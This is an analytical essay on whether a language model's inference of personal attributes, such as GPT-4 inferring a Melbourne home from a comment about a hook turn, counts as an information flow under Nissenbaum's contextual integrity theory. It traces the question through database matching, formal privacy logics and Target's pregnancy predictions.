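# Whether a language model's inference counts as an information flow under contextual integrity

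## What contextual integrity means by a flow, and why an inference is hard to place

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where the norms of a social setting, such as health care or education, determine what is appropriate. Nissenbaum developed it to explain why people objected to databases, surveillance cameras and online records even when the information was in some sense already public. Computer scientists have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant framework for work on privacy in these models.

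Language models also expose a difficulty in contextual integrity, which concerns the movement of information between parties. A model can infer from a person's writing something that the person never wrote and nobody else supplied, and it is then far from obvious that any information moved.

### Flows, contexts and norms

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines flow as the "passage or transmission" of information from one or more parties to others. She chose the word because it is neutral. She rejected "share", "collect", "disseminate", "communicate" and several others because each brings in assumptions that a theory ought to make explicit. For instance, "share" usually implies that someone meant to pass the information on, and "collect" implies that someone went looking for it. A flow requires only that information pass from one party to another,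 and it can happen even if the person the information concerns is unwilling or unaware.

A flow is not harmful in itself. In the stock example from cryptography, Alice and Bob talk while Eve listens in. For Nissenbaum, whether Eve violates their privacy depends on who she is, what Alice and Bob are discussing and the terms on which she hears it.

Those details get their significance from a context. In this theory, a context is a social domain with its own roles, activities, kinds of information and purposes. Health care, for example, has physicians and patients, examinations, diagnoses and prescriptions, and its aims include curing disease and relieving pain. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, warns against using the word more loosely to mean a technical platform, an industry or a company's business model. If the business model were the context, each company would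 in effect write the norms for its own conduct. So a web forum is not a context in her sense, although people may go to one for friendship, politics or medical advice.

Each context has informational norms, which are rules, set by law or custom, about which flows are appropriate. For example, co-workers do not ask one another about salaries, but building owners expect prospective tenants to show their finances. A fully stated norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes).

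Nissenbaum's example from 2015 is a mortgage application. The applicant signs a waiver so that the bank can obtain her credit report from Equifax, a credit bureau. Equifax is the sender, the bank is the recipient and the applicant is the data subject. The information type covers the fields of a credit report, and the transmission principle is "with the information subject's signed waiver". Nissenbaum compares the transmission principle to a sluicegate. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but others include confidentiality, a legal warrant, sale and reciprocity. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) represents a flow as a tuple (s, r, u, a, t), in which information a about subject u goes from sender s to receiver r under transmission principle t.

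An analyst has to specify all five parameters. In *Position*, a critique of how machine-learning researchers use the theory, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that leaving any of them out makes the result inconclusive. Nissenbaum's example of a street camera shows why. People in the street can see the passers-by who see them, but they can't see whoever is watching through the camera, so the transmission principle of reciprocity no longer holds. A description without the transmission principle would miss this change, as the camera's defenders do when they argue that nothing has changed because passers-by can already see anyone in the street.

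Evaluation takes two steps. The analyst first maps the flows that a practice produces and compares them with the norms already entrenched in the context. A priest who repeats a confession to a third party has changed the recipient and broken confidentiality, so the flow is, at first sight, a violation.

That verdict is provisional, because some new flows are better than what they replace. In the second step, the analyst therefore compares the old and new flows in three layers: the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, then the purposes of the context itself. Those purposes can support or oppose what the individual wants. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine and is therefore a reason for confidentiality. But the need to control contagious disease may be a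 reason to tell public health officials regardless of what the patient wants.

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of entrenched norms because she takes them to embody a settled compromise between interests. She concedes that critics may find this naïve, and that many new practices have no obvious predecessor to compare them with. In those cases the analyst must still map the flow but may skip the comparison and go straight to the weighing. Both the comparison and the weighing require a described flow, so neither can be done if an inference is not a flow.

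### What counts as an inference

In this report, inferring means deriving a statement about a person from other information. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) describe inference by AI as "producing new information from old". The inferred attribute is the property that the statement assigns to the person, such as a home city or a pregnancy, whether or not the statement is true.

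Language models also reveal personal information in two other ways, and discussions of privacy often conflate all three. One is memorisation. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a model's exact repetition of sequences from its training data, typically when a prompt supplies the preceding words. For example, a model might reproduce someone's telephone number from a web page it was trained on. Memorisation can reveal only what was in the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text that a user gives it.

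The other is repetition of the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in a hospital letter and asks for help with an email to an employer, and the model mentions the diagnosis in the email. That may be a serious breach, but the model repeated the diagnosis from the letter rather than inferring it.

Both cases are fairly easy to analyse under contextual integrity. The telephone number and the diagnosis each existed as a statement before the model produced it, so an analyst can trace where it came from and on what terms it was shared. Research has nonetheless concentrated on memorisation. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) covers 1,322 papers on privacy in AI and machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and finds that memorisation gets more attention than its harm warrants. It treats leaks from material given to a model, and what it calls "deep inference", as separate risks.

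The line between inference and repetition is not always clear, because every inference by a language model draws on things it learned in training, and some inferences are so short that they hardly differ from repetition. For practical purposes, the model has inferred a statement about a particular person if no source already contained that statement.

### The hook-turn comment

Staab and colleagues illustrate their study of Reddit profiles with a comment under a post about commuting. The pseudonymous writer complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turning right first pulls over to the left of the junction and waits there for the lights to change. The manoeuvre is characteristic of Melbourne, and OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly inferred from it that the writer came from there, although the writer had not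 meant to reveal a location.

Two events need describing, the posting of the comment and the conclusion that the writer lives in Melbourne.

| Parameter | Posting the comment | Concluding that the writer lives in Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The writer | The writer, the model, the company that runs it, or nobody |
| Recipient | People who read the thread | Whoever put the comment to the model |
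| Data subject | The writer | The writer |
| Information type | A complaint about a commute | Home city |
| Transmission principle | By choice, under a pseudonym, for anyone to read | Unclear |

The posting is an ordinary flow. For the model's conclusion, the data subject and information type are just as clear, and the recipient is clear enough if a person was using the model. The sender and the transmission principle are harder to identify.

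It is hard to identify the sender. Only the writer knew the home city from the start, but the writer sent a complaint about traffic. The model produced the word "Melbourne", so perhaps the sender is the model or the company that runs it. But that doesn't explain how the company got the information, since it had received only the complaint. If the person at the keyboard runs the model on their own computer, the sender and recipient are the same party, and the "party to party" in Nissenbaum's definition no longer applies.

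The transmission principle is also hard to identify. The writer agreed to make the comment public under a pseudonym. It is doubtful that those terms extend to a home city, since a pseudonym is meant to keep the writer's life separate from the account. Nobody set a condition on sharing the home city, because nobody thought they were sharing it. In the tuple, u and a have values, but s and t are blank.

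Before the inference, someone copies the comment from the thread into a model, and afterwards the model's answer appears on someone's screen. Both steps look like flows, and either could be inappropriate. A stranger who gathers a person's entire posting history, for example, is a very different recipient from a fellow commuter reading one thread. But if the forum's own operator runs the model on a comment it already rightfully holds, the copying raises no new objection, and the answer goes to a party that already had the information behind it. The comment's writer might still be troubled by the inference itself, which produces a home city that was in nobody's message.

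Engelmann and Nissenbaum grant that flows which preserve contextual integrity may still "yield inappropriate data flows" through clever inference. "Yield" could mean either that the inference is itself the inappropriate flow or that it makes one possible.

### Three readings

The subject-flow reading treats an inference as itself a flow, with the data subject as its source. On this reading, the writer unknowingly passed on a home city along with the complaint, and Nissenbaum's neutral word allows for unknowing senders. An analyst can then judge the inference like any other way strangers learn where someone lives.

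Under the new-type reading, no information flows when the model infers a home city from a traffic complaint. The inference creates information of a new type, and the norms for home cities apply to any later flow of that information. Nissenbaum's 2019 treatment of inferred data is closest to this reading.

On the gap reading, inferring something about a person can wrong them even though no information passes between parties. The current theory cannot account for that wrong, so it needs an addition, perhaps another parameter or a use restriction, which would limit what a holder may do with information rather than who may receive it.

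In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) explicitly adopt the gap reading. They claim that contextual integrity excludes information inferred from other data and so cannot identify privacy violations in many AI services, and they propose to define privacy by the harms it prevents instead. They overstate the exclusion. Nissenbaum excludes raw signals, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, which mean nothing until somebody interprets them, and she maintains that the theory can account for inferred data. An inference such as "lives in Melbourne" already has meaning, so it is not a raw signal.

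Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from engineering. They audit "skills", installable packages of instructions and code that extend an AI assistant. They list inferring as a separate operation from reading, saving, sending and deleting, because it may create a risk without any further collection or disclosure. They also add several signals to the five parameters. One of these, "derivation", records whether a skill creates a new sensitive attribute, and they label it their own extension of contextual integrity. Whether they treat an inference as a violation depends on the skill's stated purpose and the norms of the domain. Their design shows that auditors find such an addition convenient, but not that the theory needs one, since a defender of the new-type reading could record the same event as a change of information type.

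### Four tests

A sound answer should identify the sender or explain why the inference doesn't need one. Under the subject-flow reading, the sender is the writer. Even an unwilling writer can be a sender, because Nissenbaum counts "coerced" among the possible transmission principles. But a person who is coerced into giving up a fact hands over the fact itself, while the writer of the comment handed over a clue, and the rest came from what the model had learned about traffic rules in Australia. Under the new-type reading, the inference itself doesn't need a sender, and there is an ordinary sender as soon as somebody passes the result on.

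The analysis should also identify which norm applies. If the norms for traffic complaints also cover whatever a reader can infer from a complaint, the writer's home city is as public as the comment. If the norms for home cities apply, a stranger who works out where a pseudonymous poster lives, without being told by the poster, has probably departed from one. There may also be no applicable norm. Nissenbaum observed in 2015 that explicit norms cover only a fraction of possible flows, and that they cover more of them in a courtroom or a hospital than at an informal social gathering. A thread about commuting is more like the gathering. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that the appropriateness of a flow can be indeterminate where no norm exists, though an analyst can still ask whether the flow serves or damages the purposes of the context.

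If someone runs the model at home, reads "Melbourne" and never tells anyone, there is no later flow to assess on the new-type reading. That may be the right result. Any Melbourne driver who read the comment would have recognised the hook turn, and hardly anyone would accuse that driver of violating privacy. Anyone who thinks the person running the model did violate privacy has to explain how the two cases differ, and it isn't enough to say that a model made the inference. But a conclusion can do harm even if it is never passed on. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which argues from the Indian Supreme Court's recognition of a right to privacy, points out that an inferred attribution can affect someone's employment, access to services or official treatment without any fresh disclosure of confidential data. An employer who wants only local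 staff could run the model on an applicant's old comments, act on the answer and tell no one.

Finally, the conclusion may be false. The writer may have moved away since posting, or may drive in one of the other places that have hook turns. In that case the writer never sent out a true statement about their home city, so it is hard to say what flowed under the subject-flow reading. The new-type reading fits this case better, because a wrong home city in a file is still information of that type and can still reach the wrong people. But the writer's main complaint might be that the file is mistaken, and a right to correct the source would not help, since the comment was accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* describes a similar case, in which a job applicant accepts the record of their past employment and disputes only its interpretation as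 evidence of poor integrity.

Errors of this kind are likely enough to matter. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many of the most striking claims about what AI can infer rely on data with little conceptual connection to the inferred trait. One of their examples is a model that classifies people as Democrats or Republicans by the shape of their faces with 72% accuracy, so it misclassifies more than a quarter of them.

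## 1980 to 2010: database matching and the first formal model

Long before language models, people worried that harmless statements could add up to a damaging one. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison told the best-known story about this in her 1980 article *Privacy and the Limits of Law*. At a party, a guest asks a priest whether he has heard anything unusual in the confessional. The priest replies that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. A few minutes later, an elegant man joins the group and greets the priest warmly. When the guests ask how the two know each other, the man says he was the first person to confess to the priest.

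Neither remark alone exposes anybody, because the priest named no one and the man mentioned only that he had once been to confession. A guest who heard both now knows the man is a murderer, although nobody said so.

Gavison could easily count this as a loss of privacy. She defined privacy as a limitation of others' access to a person "through information, attention, or physical proximity". Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, present this definition alongside several rivals. Under her definition, the guest has gained access to the man through information, no matter how the guest obtained it. A theory of flows has more trouble, because the story contains two flows and neither includes the damaging statement.

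### Matching welfare and payroll records

Government agencies were already combining records the way the guest combined remarks. In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began Project Match, which compared lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to find people who drew a government salary while claiming benefits they were not entitled to. Each list had an ordinary administrative purpose, and the suspicion of fraud came only from comparing them.

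Other agencies took up the method, and Congress regulated it in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Act requires agencies to sign a written agreement, and a board inside each agency to approve it, before they exchange records for a match. An agency must also verify a match independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply before it cuts off a benefit. These steps are needed because a clerk may have mistyped a Social Security number, or an employee may earn so little that the claim is lawful.

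Under contextual integrity, one can object to the exchange of records because payroll data reaches a new recipient, the welfare agency, on terms the employee did not encounter when taking the job. But that objection no longer applies if one office already holds both lists lawfully, just as it did not apply to the forum operator with the hook-turn comment. The duty to verify would still help the employee in that case, because it governs what the agency does with its conclusion.

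Nissenbaum recognized the danger. Her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, as she later recalled, sorted the threats from digital technology into monitoring and surveillance, dissemination and communication, and aggregation and analysis. Surveillance and dissemination plainly move information, and so does aggregation when the records come from different holders, but analysis need not. Yet Nissenbaum (2007) had described contextual integrity as an account of privacy "in terms of the transfer of personal information". She added that she was not proposing it as a full definition of privacy, which left room for other kinds of wrongs. Her 2019 thesis that privacy *is* the appropriate flow of personal information leaves much less room for them.

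In the earliest version of the theory, inference may have counted as a kind of transfer. Shmatikov's lecture summary of Nissenbaum's 2004 article lists "inferred" alongside "volunteered" and "mandated" among the norms for how information passes from one party to another. If so, a friend who works out that you are unhappy has received the information from you, much as if you had volunteered it, and the subject-flow reading has an early precedent. But one word in a lecturer's list is weak evidence. The formal model that Nissenbaum helped to write two years later is a better source, because an inference needs a definite place in its notation.

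### Agents, messages and norms

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated parts of the theory into logic so that a computer could check a record of who told what to whom. They wanted a language that could express American statutes: HIPAA for medical records, COPPA for children's data online and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial data. Existing access-control languages mostly dealt with who may open which file. The new one also covered whom the information was about and what had happened before a disclosure or had to happen afterwards.

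The notation is compact. Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, a set of lecture slides that happens to share the title of Nissenbaum's book, lays it out as follows, with a few letters changed here for clarity:

- P is the set of agents and T the set of attributes, such as "postal address" or "diagnosis".
- The knowledge state κ is a set of triples (p, q, t), each meaning that agent p knows attribute t of agent q.
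- A message m has a content, written content(m), which is a set of pairs (q, t): attribute t of agent q.
- Agents hold roles, such as doctor or patient, and each role belongs to one context.

When agent r receives the message m, the knowledge state grows from κ to κ′ = κ ∪ ({r} × content(m)). Agent r now knows everything in the message, and nobody else's knowledge changes. A run of the system is a trace, a sequence that records the knowledge state, the roles people hold and the action someone takes at each step.

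Norms then sort acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. A positive norm states a condition under which a transmission may happen, and a negative norm states a condition that it must meet. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a 2011 account of this line of research, give the rule for combining them. If φ⁺ stands for the positive norms that apply and φ⁻ for the negative ones, a transmission complies when

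(φ⁺₁ ∨ … ∨ φ⁺ₙ) ∧ (φ⁻₁ ∧ … ∧ φ⁻ₘ)

is true, so one permission is enough but every prohibition counts. HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment, which is a positive norm. It also demands the patient's authorisation before most disclosures of psychotherapy notes, which is a negative one. A psychiatrist who sends such notes to a colleague for treatment has the permission and still needs the authorisation.

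The norms are written in temporal logic, which has operators for "at some earlier time" and "at some later time", because many privacy rules depend on the order of events. A bank may pass on a customer's data only if the customer has already had a chance to opt out. A hospital that lists a comatose patient in its directory must offer the chance to opt out once that becomes practicable. Whether a norm allows a message can therefore depend on what happens before or after it, which matters in the example of the priest.

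According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the 2006 work specified norms in first-order logic, which can generalise over all agents and messages, but could enforce only the propositional part, which lacks that ability. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) also objects that the model presupposes explicit norms, well-known contexts and a definite role for everyone involved; a thread about commuting has hardly any of these.

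### Computation rules

The model represents inference with computation rules. Each rule links attributes that an agent knows about a person to another attribute that the agent can work out from them. For instance, the rule ({address}, postcode) means that anyone who knows a person's address can derive the postcode.

An agent adds the attributes it derives to its own knowledge. *The Evolving Path of "the Right to Be Left Alone"* (2021), a survey of privacy research, accordingly lists "received messages" and "inferred attributes" as separate results of the agents' interaction. But the norms in the 2006 model govern only transmission, so they apply to a derived attribute only if it belongs to the content of a message.

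Suppose a negative norm bars insurers from receiving postcodes, because a postcode is a good guide to income. Alice applies for car insurance and gives her street address without the postcode. Her message m has content(m) = {(Alice, address)}. Once it arrives, κ contains (insurer, Alice, address), and the computation rule adds (insurer, Alice, postcode). Has anyone broken the norm?

That depends on whether the content of a message is *closed* under the computation rules, meaning that a message counts as containing whatever its recipient could derive from it. With closure, content(m) also includes (Alice, postcode), and the norm forbids the message. The derived attribute then has a recipient and a sender, Alice herself, which expresses the subject-flow reading formally.

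Without closure, the message complies with the norms even though the insurer learns the postcode. The norms for postcodes apply only when the insurer passes the postcode to someone else, such as a data broker, because that second message contains (Alice, postcode) and has the insurer as its sender. The new-type reading would give the same result.

Closure looks safer because it catches the insurer at once, but it can be too restrictive. Every pair in a message needs a positive norm to permit it, so anyone allowed to send an address must also be allowed to send everything derivable from it. That is tolerable for postcodes. But under closure the hook-turn comment, a complaint about traffic, would contain the writer's home city, and the writer could properly post it only where posting one's home city was also appropriate. The same words would contain the city for a driver from Melbourne but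 not for a reader who has never heard of a hook turn. *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (Benthall 2018) rejects the assumption that data carries its meaning inside it and defines flow by cause instead.

### The priest's story in the notation

Closure cannot rescue the model when the premises arrive separately. Call the priest R, the man M and the guest G, and define three attributes of the priest:

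- a: his first confessor had committed a murder
- b: his first confessor was M
- c: he heard M confess to a murder

The computation rule is ({a, b}, c). The story then runs as follows.

| Step | Content of the message | What the guest knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The priest speaks to the guest | {(R, a)} | (G, R, a) |
| The man speaks to the guest | {(R, b)} | (G, R, a) and (G, R, b) |
| The guest draws the conclusion | no message | (G, R, a), (G, R, b) and (G, R, c) |

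The guest knows the conclusion c, but no message contains it. Closing each message under the rule does not add c, since neither message contains both a and b. A norm applied to one message at a time is therefore not violated when the damage occurs.

Arguably, the priest was at fault from the start, because a priest should not repeat a confession even without a name. The model can express this as a negative norm against sending *a*. But he would have broken that norm just as badly if the man had never come to the party, so the norm covers the priest's indiscretion but not the man's exposure.

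Temporal logic offers a better reply, because a norm can refer to earlier and later messages. One norm could forbid anyone to tell the guest b once the guest has heard a. The man would then break the norm, although he doesn't know what the priest said and is the person it was meant to protect. Another norm could allow the priest to say a only if the guest never afterwards learns b. This rightly makes the priest responsible, but he can't ensure that the condition is met. Datta and colleagues report that Barth and colleagues call an action strongly compliant if the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the policy. The priest's remark passes this test because the man might have stayed at home, and the violation occurs only when someone else tells the guest b.

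Whoever writes either norm must also have thought of this particular combination beforehand. A hospital can, within limits, list the combinations that worry it. Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, because the model uses inference rules that nobody gave it. GPT-4, for example, inferred a city from a complaint about a junction, though no one had given it a rule for doing so.

The encoding in the table is also slightly artificial because it records everything as an attribute of the priest, even the final triple, which ruins the man. A computation rule relates attributes of the same person. It can't combine a fact about the priest with one about the man to produce a new fact about the man, at least not without an extra rule for recognising that "his first confessor" and "the man by the door" are the same person. Welfare matching fits the notation far better. Both files list people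 by Social Security number, so "receives welfare" and "draws a federal salary" are already attributes of the same agent, and a rule can combine them into "may be overpaid".

Two further simplifications in the formal model matter for language models. The triple (p, q, t) records that p knows attribute t of q, but not the attribute's value, so it represents an insurer with the right postcode the same way as one with the wrong postcode. The formal model's rules also either apply or don't, so it can't represent a guess, such as that someone who mentions a hook turn probably lives in Melbourne.

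### Tags and suspicions

In the 2011 version of the logic, the sender instead tags each message with the attributes it carries, and a hierarchy records which attributes are kinds of others. Psychotherapy notes are a kind of health information, for example, so a ban on sending health information also covers the notes. The hierarchy was built to apply general rules to specific cases. It helps little with inference, because the dangerous attribute is often not among the tags.

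Datta and colleagues work through a sample policy that shows this. An organisation may send a person's health information only to that person's doctor for treatment, or with the person's earlier consent. In the logic, a message satisfies the policy automatically if none of its tags falls under health information. Suppose a clinic's shop sends a marketing firm a customer's purchases, tagged "purchases", and the firm concludes from unscented lotion and vitamin tablets that she is pregnant. The message satisfies the policy because "purchases" does not fall under health information. A more scrupulous sender might have added the tag "pregnancy", but only after drawing the same inference.

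The logic does have a place for people's conclusions, as conditions on later disclosures. HIPAA, for example, lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused the death. The logic represents this suspicion as a predicate that a computer can't evaluate, and the auditing procedure leaves it for a human to decide. The norm doesn't address whether the hospital was entitled to form the suspicion. According to a footnote, the logic can also govern uses of information, which a transmission principle doesn't cover.

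### A definition for language models

Nineteen years after the first model, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, wrote a much shorter definition as part of a method for training language models to apply privacy law. Their introduction names the problem: a model may leak private information "through inference over seemingly innocuous inputs". The definition itself treats a context C as a tuple of subjects, senders, recipients, information types and transmission principles. A data flow F is a set of tuples (s, s_d, r, i), for subject, sender, recipient and information type. It complies with the norms of C, written F ⊢ C, on this condition:

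F ⊢ C holds if and only if, for every (s, s_d, r, i) in F, p(s, s_d, r, i) is true for at least one principle p in P.

Unlike the 2006 model, this one has no knowledge state, order of events or computation rule. It also has no negative norms, since one satisfied principle is enough for each tuple and any prohibition has to be written into the principles themselves.

The definition therefore can't detect a harmful combination. If F₁ and F₂ both comply, every tuple in either set has a principle that permits it. The same is then true of every tuple in F₁ ∪ F₂, so the union complies. If the definition permits the priest's remark and the man's remark separately, it also permits the two together. The 2006 logic could at least express an objection to the pair, though its norms would have been awkward.

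A derived attribute can still enter the definition as the information type i, but an analyst has to write the tuple and choose a sender. For the hook-turn comment, naming the comment's writer as the sender adopts the subject-flow reading, while naming the company that runs the model treats the model's answer as an ordinary flow of new information. The formula yields a verdict with either sender but provides no basis for choosing between them.

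The trained system is less rigid than the formula. Hu and colleagues reward a small open model for reaching the correct legal outcome on a case, and the model writes out its reasoning and the five parameters before it answers. Nothing prevents it from identifying an inference as it reasons. On held-out cases under HIPAA, the GDPR and the EU AI Act, its average accuracy was 88.29%, against 70.65% for the general-purpose model it descends from. That score measures agreement with recorded outcomes, so it is little evidence of how the system would treat a conclusion that nobody sent.

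A second test, which comes closer to the difficulty, has 5,844 multiple-choice questions about the parameters of each case, such as who the sender is. The trained system answered 75.33% of them correctly. Each question has four options and exactly one right answer. If a company draws a conclusion from files it already holds, people would have to agree on who the sender is before anyone could write the sender question for that case.

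## 2012 to 2019: Nissenbaum's account of data inferred from other data

Target, the American department-store chain, inferred pregnancies from real customers' purchases, much as in the example of the clinic-shop customer who bought lotion and vitamins. In *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a report for the *New York Times*, Duhigg (2012) writes that two marketing colleagues went to the statistician Andrew Pole in 2002, when he had just joined the company, and asked whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know". According to an extract from the report, published by KDnuggets (2012) under the same title, Pole found about 25 products that, taken together, let him assign each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score. He could also estimate her due date closely enough for Target to time its coupons to particular stages of the pregnancy.

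The method wasn't secret. In KDnuggets' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (2014), someone Duhigg interviewed recalls that a video of Pole's talk on the subject was already online and had drawn little attention. The article's title questions a much-repeated anecdote about a pregnant teenager, but the privacy problem is the same for an adult customer whose mail nobody else opens, because she sent Target a record of her purchases and never told it about a pregnancy.

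In her 2019 article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum uses the case to ask which norms apply to information a company has inferred.

### Moving up the data chain

Nissenbaum describes a food chain of data in which higher-order data is a function of lower-order data, as a pregnancy score is a function of purchases. The terms are relative, so a purchase history is higher-order than the till's record of a single sale but lower-order than the pregnancy score. The scheme also fits older cases such as Gavison's story, where the guest's conclusion that someone is a murderer is higher-order data inferred from two remarks.

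Almost any kind of reasoning can be used to infer higher-order data from lower-order data. A border agent who learns that a traveller was born in the United States uses a legal rule to infer that the traveller is a citizen. A doctor infers a high risk of heart disease from blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and habits such as smoking, because studies have found that these are associated with it. Facebook can make a statistical guess that a user is gay from the user's position in a network of friends.

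Analysts may also find a pattern in a large dataset and apply it to people who were never in it, which is a problem for the subject-flow reading. A new customer's purchase of lotion and vitamins suggests she is pregnant only because earlier pregnant customers bought similar items, and she didn't send Target that pattern. Nissenbaum's definition of flow allows for several senders, but the earlier customers sent information about themselves, not about her. The Facebook case is more complicated because a friendship involves two people, and either may have disclosed it.

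Analysts infer some categories that did not exist before their analysis. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal records, sort consumers under labels such as "Bible lifestyle", "urban scramble" and "rural everlasting". "Rural everlasting" covers older, less educated rural people with low net worth. Unlike heart disease, which doctors named long ago and can often detect by other means, this category has no independent existence. A broker presumably found a cluster of traits that went with certain buying habits and named it.

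Nissenbaum sees little difference, for privacy, between a medical diagnosis and a data broker's category. Medicine also has constructed categories, such as irritable bowel syndrome, which names a common grouping of symptoms. Both kinds of label matter to her because they single people out for different treatment. A patient with heart disease may get preventive care or a higher insurance premium, and a person whom a broker labels "rural everlasting" may get fewer discounts.

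This position is sensible, but it leaves the new-type reading with a difficulty, because a new type of information may have no entrenched norm. Most people have some idea of who ought to know about a heart condition, but few outside marketing have any idea who ought to know that a person is "rural everlasting", so no entrenched norm covers that label. Pole's score is somewhere in between, because pregnancy is a familiar category but a numerical likelihood of pregnancy, with a due date attached, is not.

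Nissenbaum also raises a harder case but sets it aside as too speculative. Machine learning could group people by how susceptible they are to some treatment without producing any concept. A shop's system, for example, might learn to show certain customers higher prices. Without a label there would be no information type, so the new-type reading would have nothing to attach norms to.

### The industry's argument

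Target's conduct seems wrong as a matter of common sense, yet nobody has made a decisive case against it. Nissenbaum attributes this to an argument that American data companies rely on and regulators have largely accepted. The companies claim that they are entitled to the lower-order data because customers handed it over in exchange for a service, under the terms of a privacy policy. They then treat the data as property, which they may buy, sell or acquire by taking over another firm. Finally, they claim that analysing data they lawfully hold harms no one's privacy, however revealing the result.

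This means that the rules for lower-order data also apply to the higher-order data inferred from it. Nissenbaum imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's records, such as weight, step counts and calories, and uses them to predict who will develop heart disease. If the rules for step counts also apply to those predictions, the insurer may treat the predictions as freely as the step counts.

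Defenders of the practice appeal to the First Amendment and the right to think. Nissenbaum reports this argument with some irritation and doesn't answer it directly, though it is the industry's best. A rule against drawing conclusions from lawfully held facts looks very much like a rule against reasoning, and a cashier who notices the vitamins can hardly avoid drawing a conclusion. The new-type reading has the advantage of allowing restrictions on what Target does with the answer while leaving it free to reason. Its drawback is that it provides no grounds for objecting to the calculation itself.

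### Whether norms travel with derived data

According to Nissenbaum, common sense suggests the opposite of the industry's view. If norms carry over from one kind of data to another at all, the norms for information about pregnancy should also apply to data about purchases of the vitamins and toiletries that reveal it. She doesn't adopt that as a general rule either.

| View | Norms for the purchases | Norms for the inferred pregnancy |
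|---|---|---|
| Industry | Those for purchases | Those for purchases |
| Common sense, on Nissenbaum's description | Those for pregnancy | Those for pregnancy |
| Nissenbaum | Open to tightening, given what purchases can reveal | Its own, which an analyst must find or work out |

The common-sense view resembles closure in the 2006 logic, where a message counts as containing whatever its recipient could derive from it. It has the same drawback, because every sale of vitamins would count as a medical disclosure, and the shop could not give its sales figures to an accountant without taking the same precautions as a clinic.

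Nissenbaum's central claim is that the reasoning an analyst uses to move up the chain does not determine the norms for the data at the top. A valid inference from purchases to pregnancy shows that Target can find out whether a customer is pregnant, but not that it may use that information or pass it on. Treating these as the same question, she writes, is "to confuse what is possible with what is morally defensible". She cites David Hume's *Treatise* here, presumably for his warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is".

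An analyst has to judge the later flows and uses of the inferred data as they would any other flow. Nissenbaum sketches such a judgment for targeted advertising, where the profiles serve the advertising networks and arguably harm the people they describe. Research has found that the practice discriminates by gender and race. There is also growing evidence that it reduces consumers' trust in online commerce, which would damage the marketplace it belongs to. Nissenbaum suggests measures narrower than a ban, such as limits on who may receive the profiles, authorisation requirements, and audits.

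This is a good reply to the industry, since the mathematics of a prediction can't justify selling it. But the independence she claims can't be complete, because the quality of an inference affects the ethical verdict even though it can't settle that verdict alone. A method that is often wrong harms people whom a better method would spare, and the analysis must count those people's interests. Nissenbaum later mentions "actuarial harms" to the unlucky people whom a system classifies wrongly.

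It is also unclear which norms apply to inferred data. When a clinic diagnoses heart disease by testing, the diagnosis falls under medical confidentiality. Nissenbaum argues that this expectation does not lapse merely because somebody could derive the same diagnosis from body weight and habits. But a fitness company is not a doctor and has not promised medical confidentiality. In her own theory, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle matter as much as the information type, so although inferred data has norms of its own, they may well differ from the clinic's even when the diagnosis is the same.

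Where no norm is available, the analyst has to go directly to the weighing. Nissenbaum (2025), in the lecture slides *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, keeps that procedure for technologies whose norms are "unclear, contested, or don't exist". This procedure will often apply to inferred data, and its answers are much less certain than those given by a rule about confessions or credit reports.

### Fertiliser, Social Security numbers and telephone records

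Nissenbaum supports the claim of independence with an analogy to the bombs that terrorists have made from ammonium nitrate fertiliser and other cheap, easily available ingredients. The Oklahoma City bomb contained roughly as much fertiliser as a farmer would use on twelve and a half acres of corn, and buying that much would have raised no suspicion. Nobody would defend making a bomb on the grounds that each ingredient was harmless. The danger of such bombs also led the US Department of Homeland Security to propose in 2011 that anyone buying more than a set amount of the fertiliser should have to register.

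The bomb analogy refutes the industry's general premise that harmless parts always make a harmless whole, since a fertiliser bomb is made from harmless parts. It does less to show how inferred data should be treated. A bomb has hardly any legitimate use outside a few trades, whereas a midwife and an insurer may both want to know about a pregnancy, for very different reasons. Inference can also be involuntary, unlike assembling a bomb. A reader who knows what a hook turn is can't avoid thinking of Melbourne when a text mentions one.

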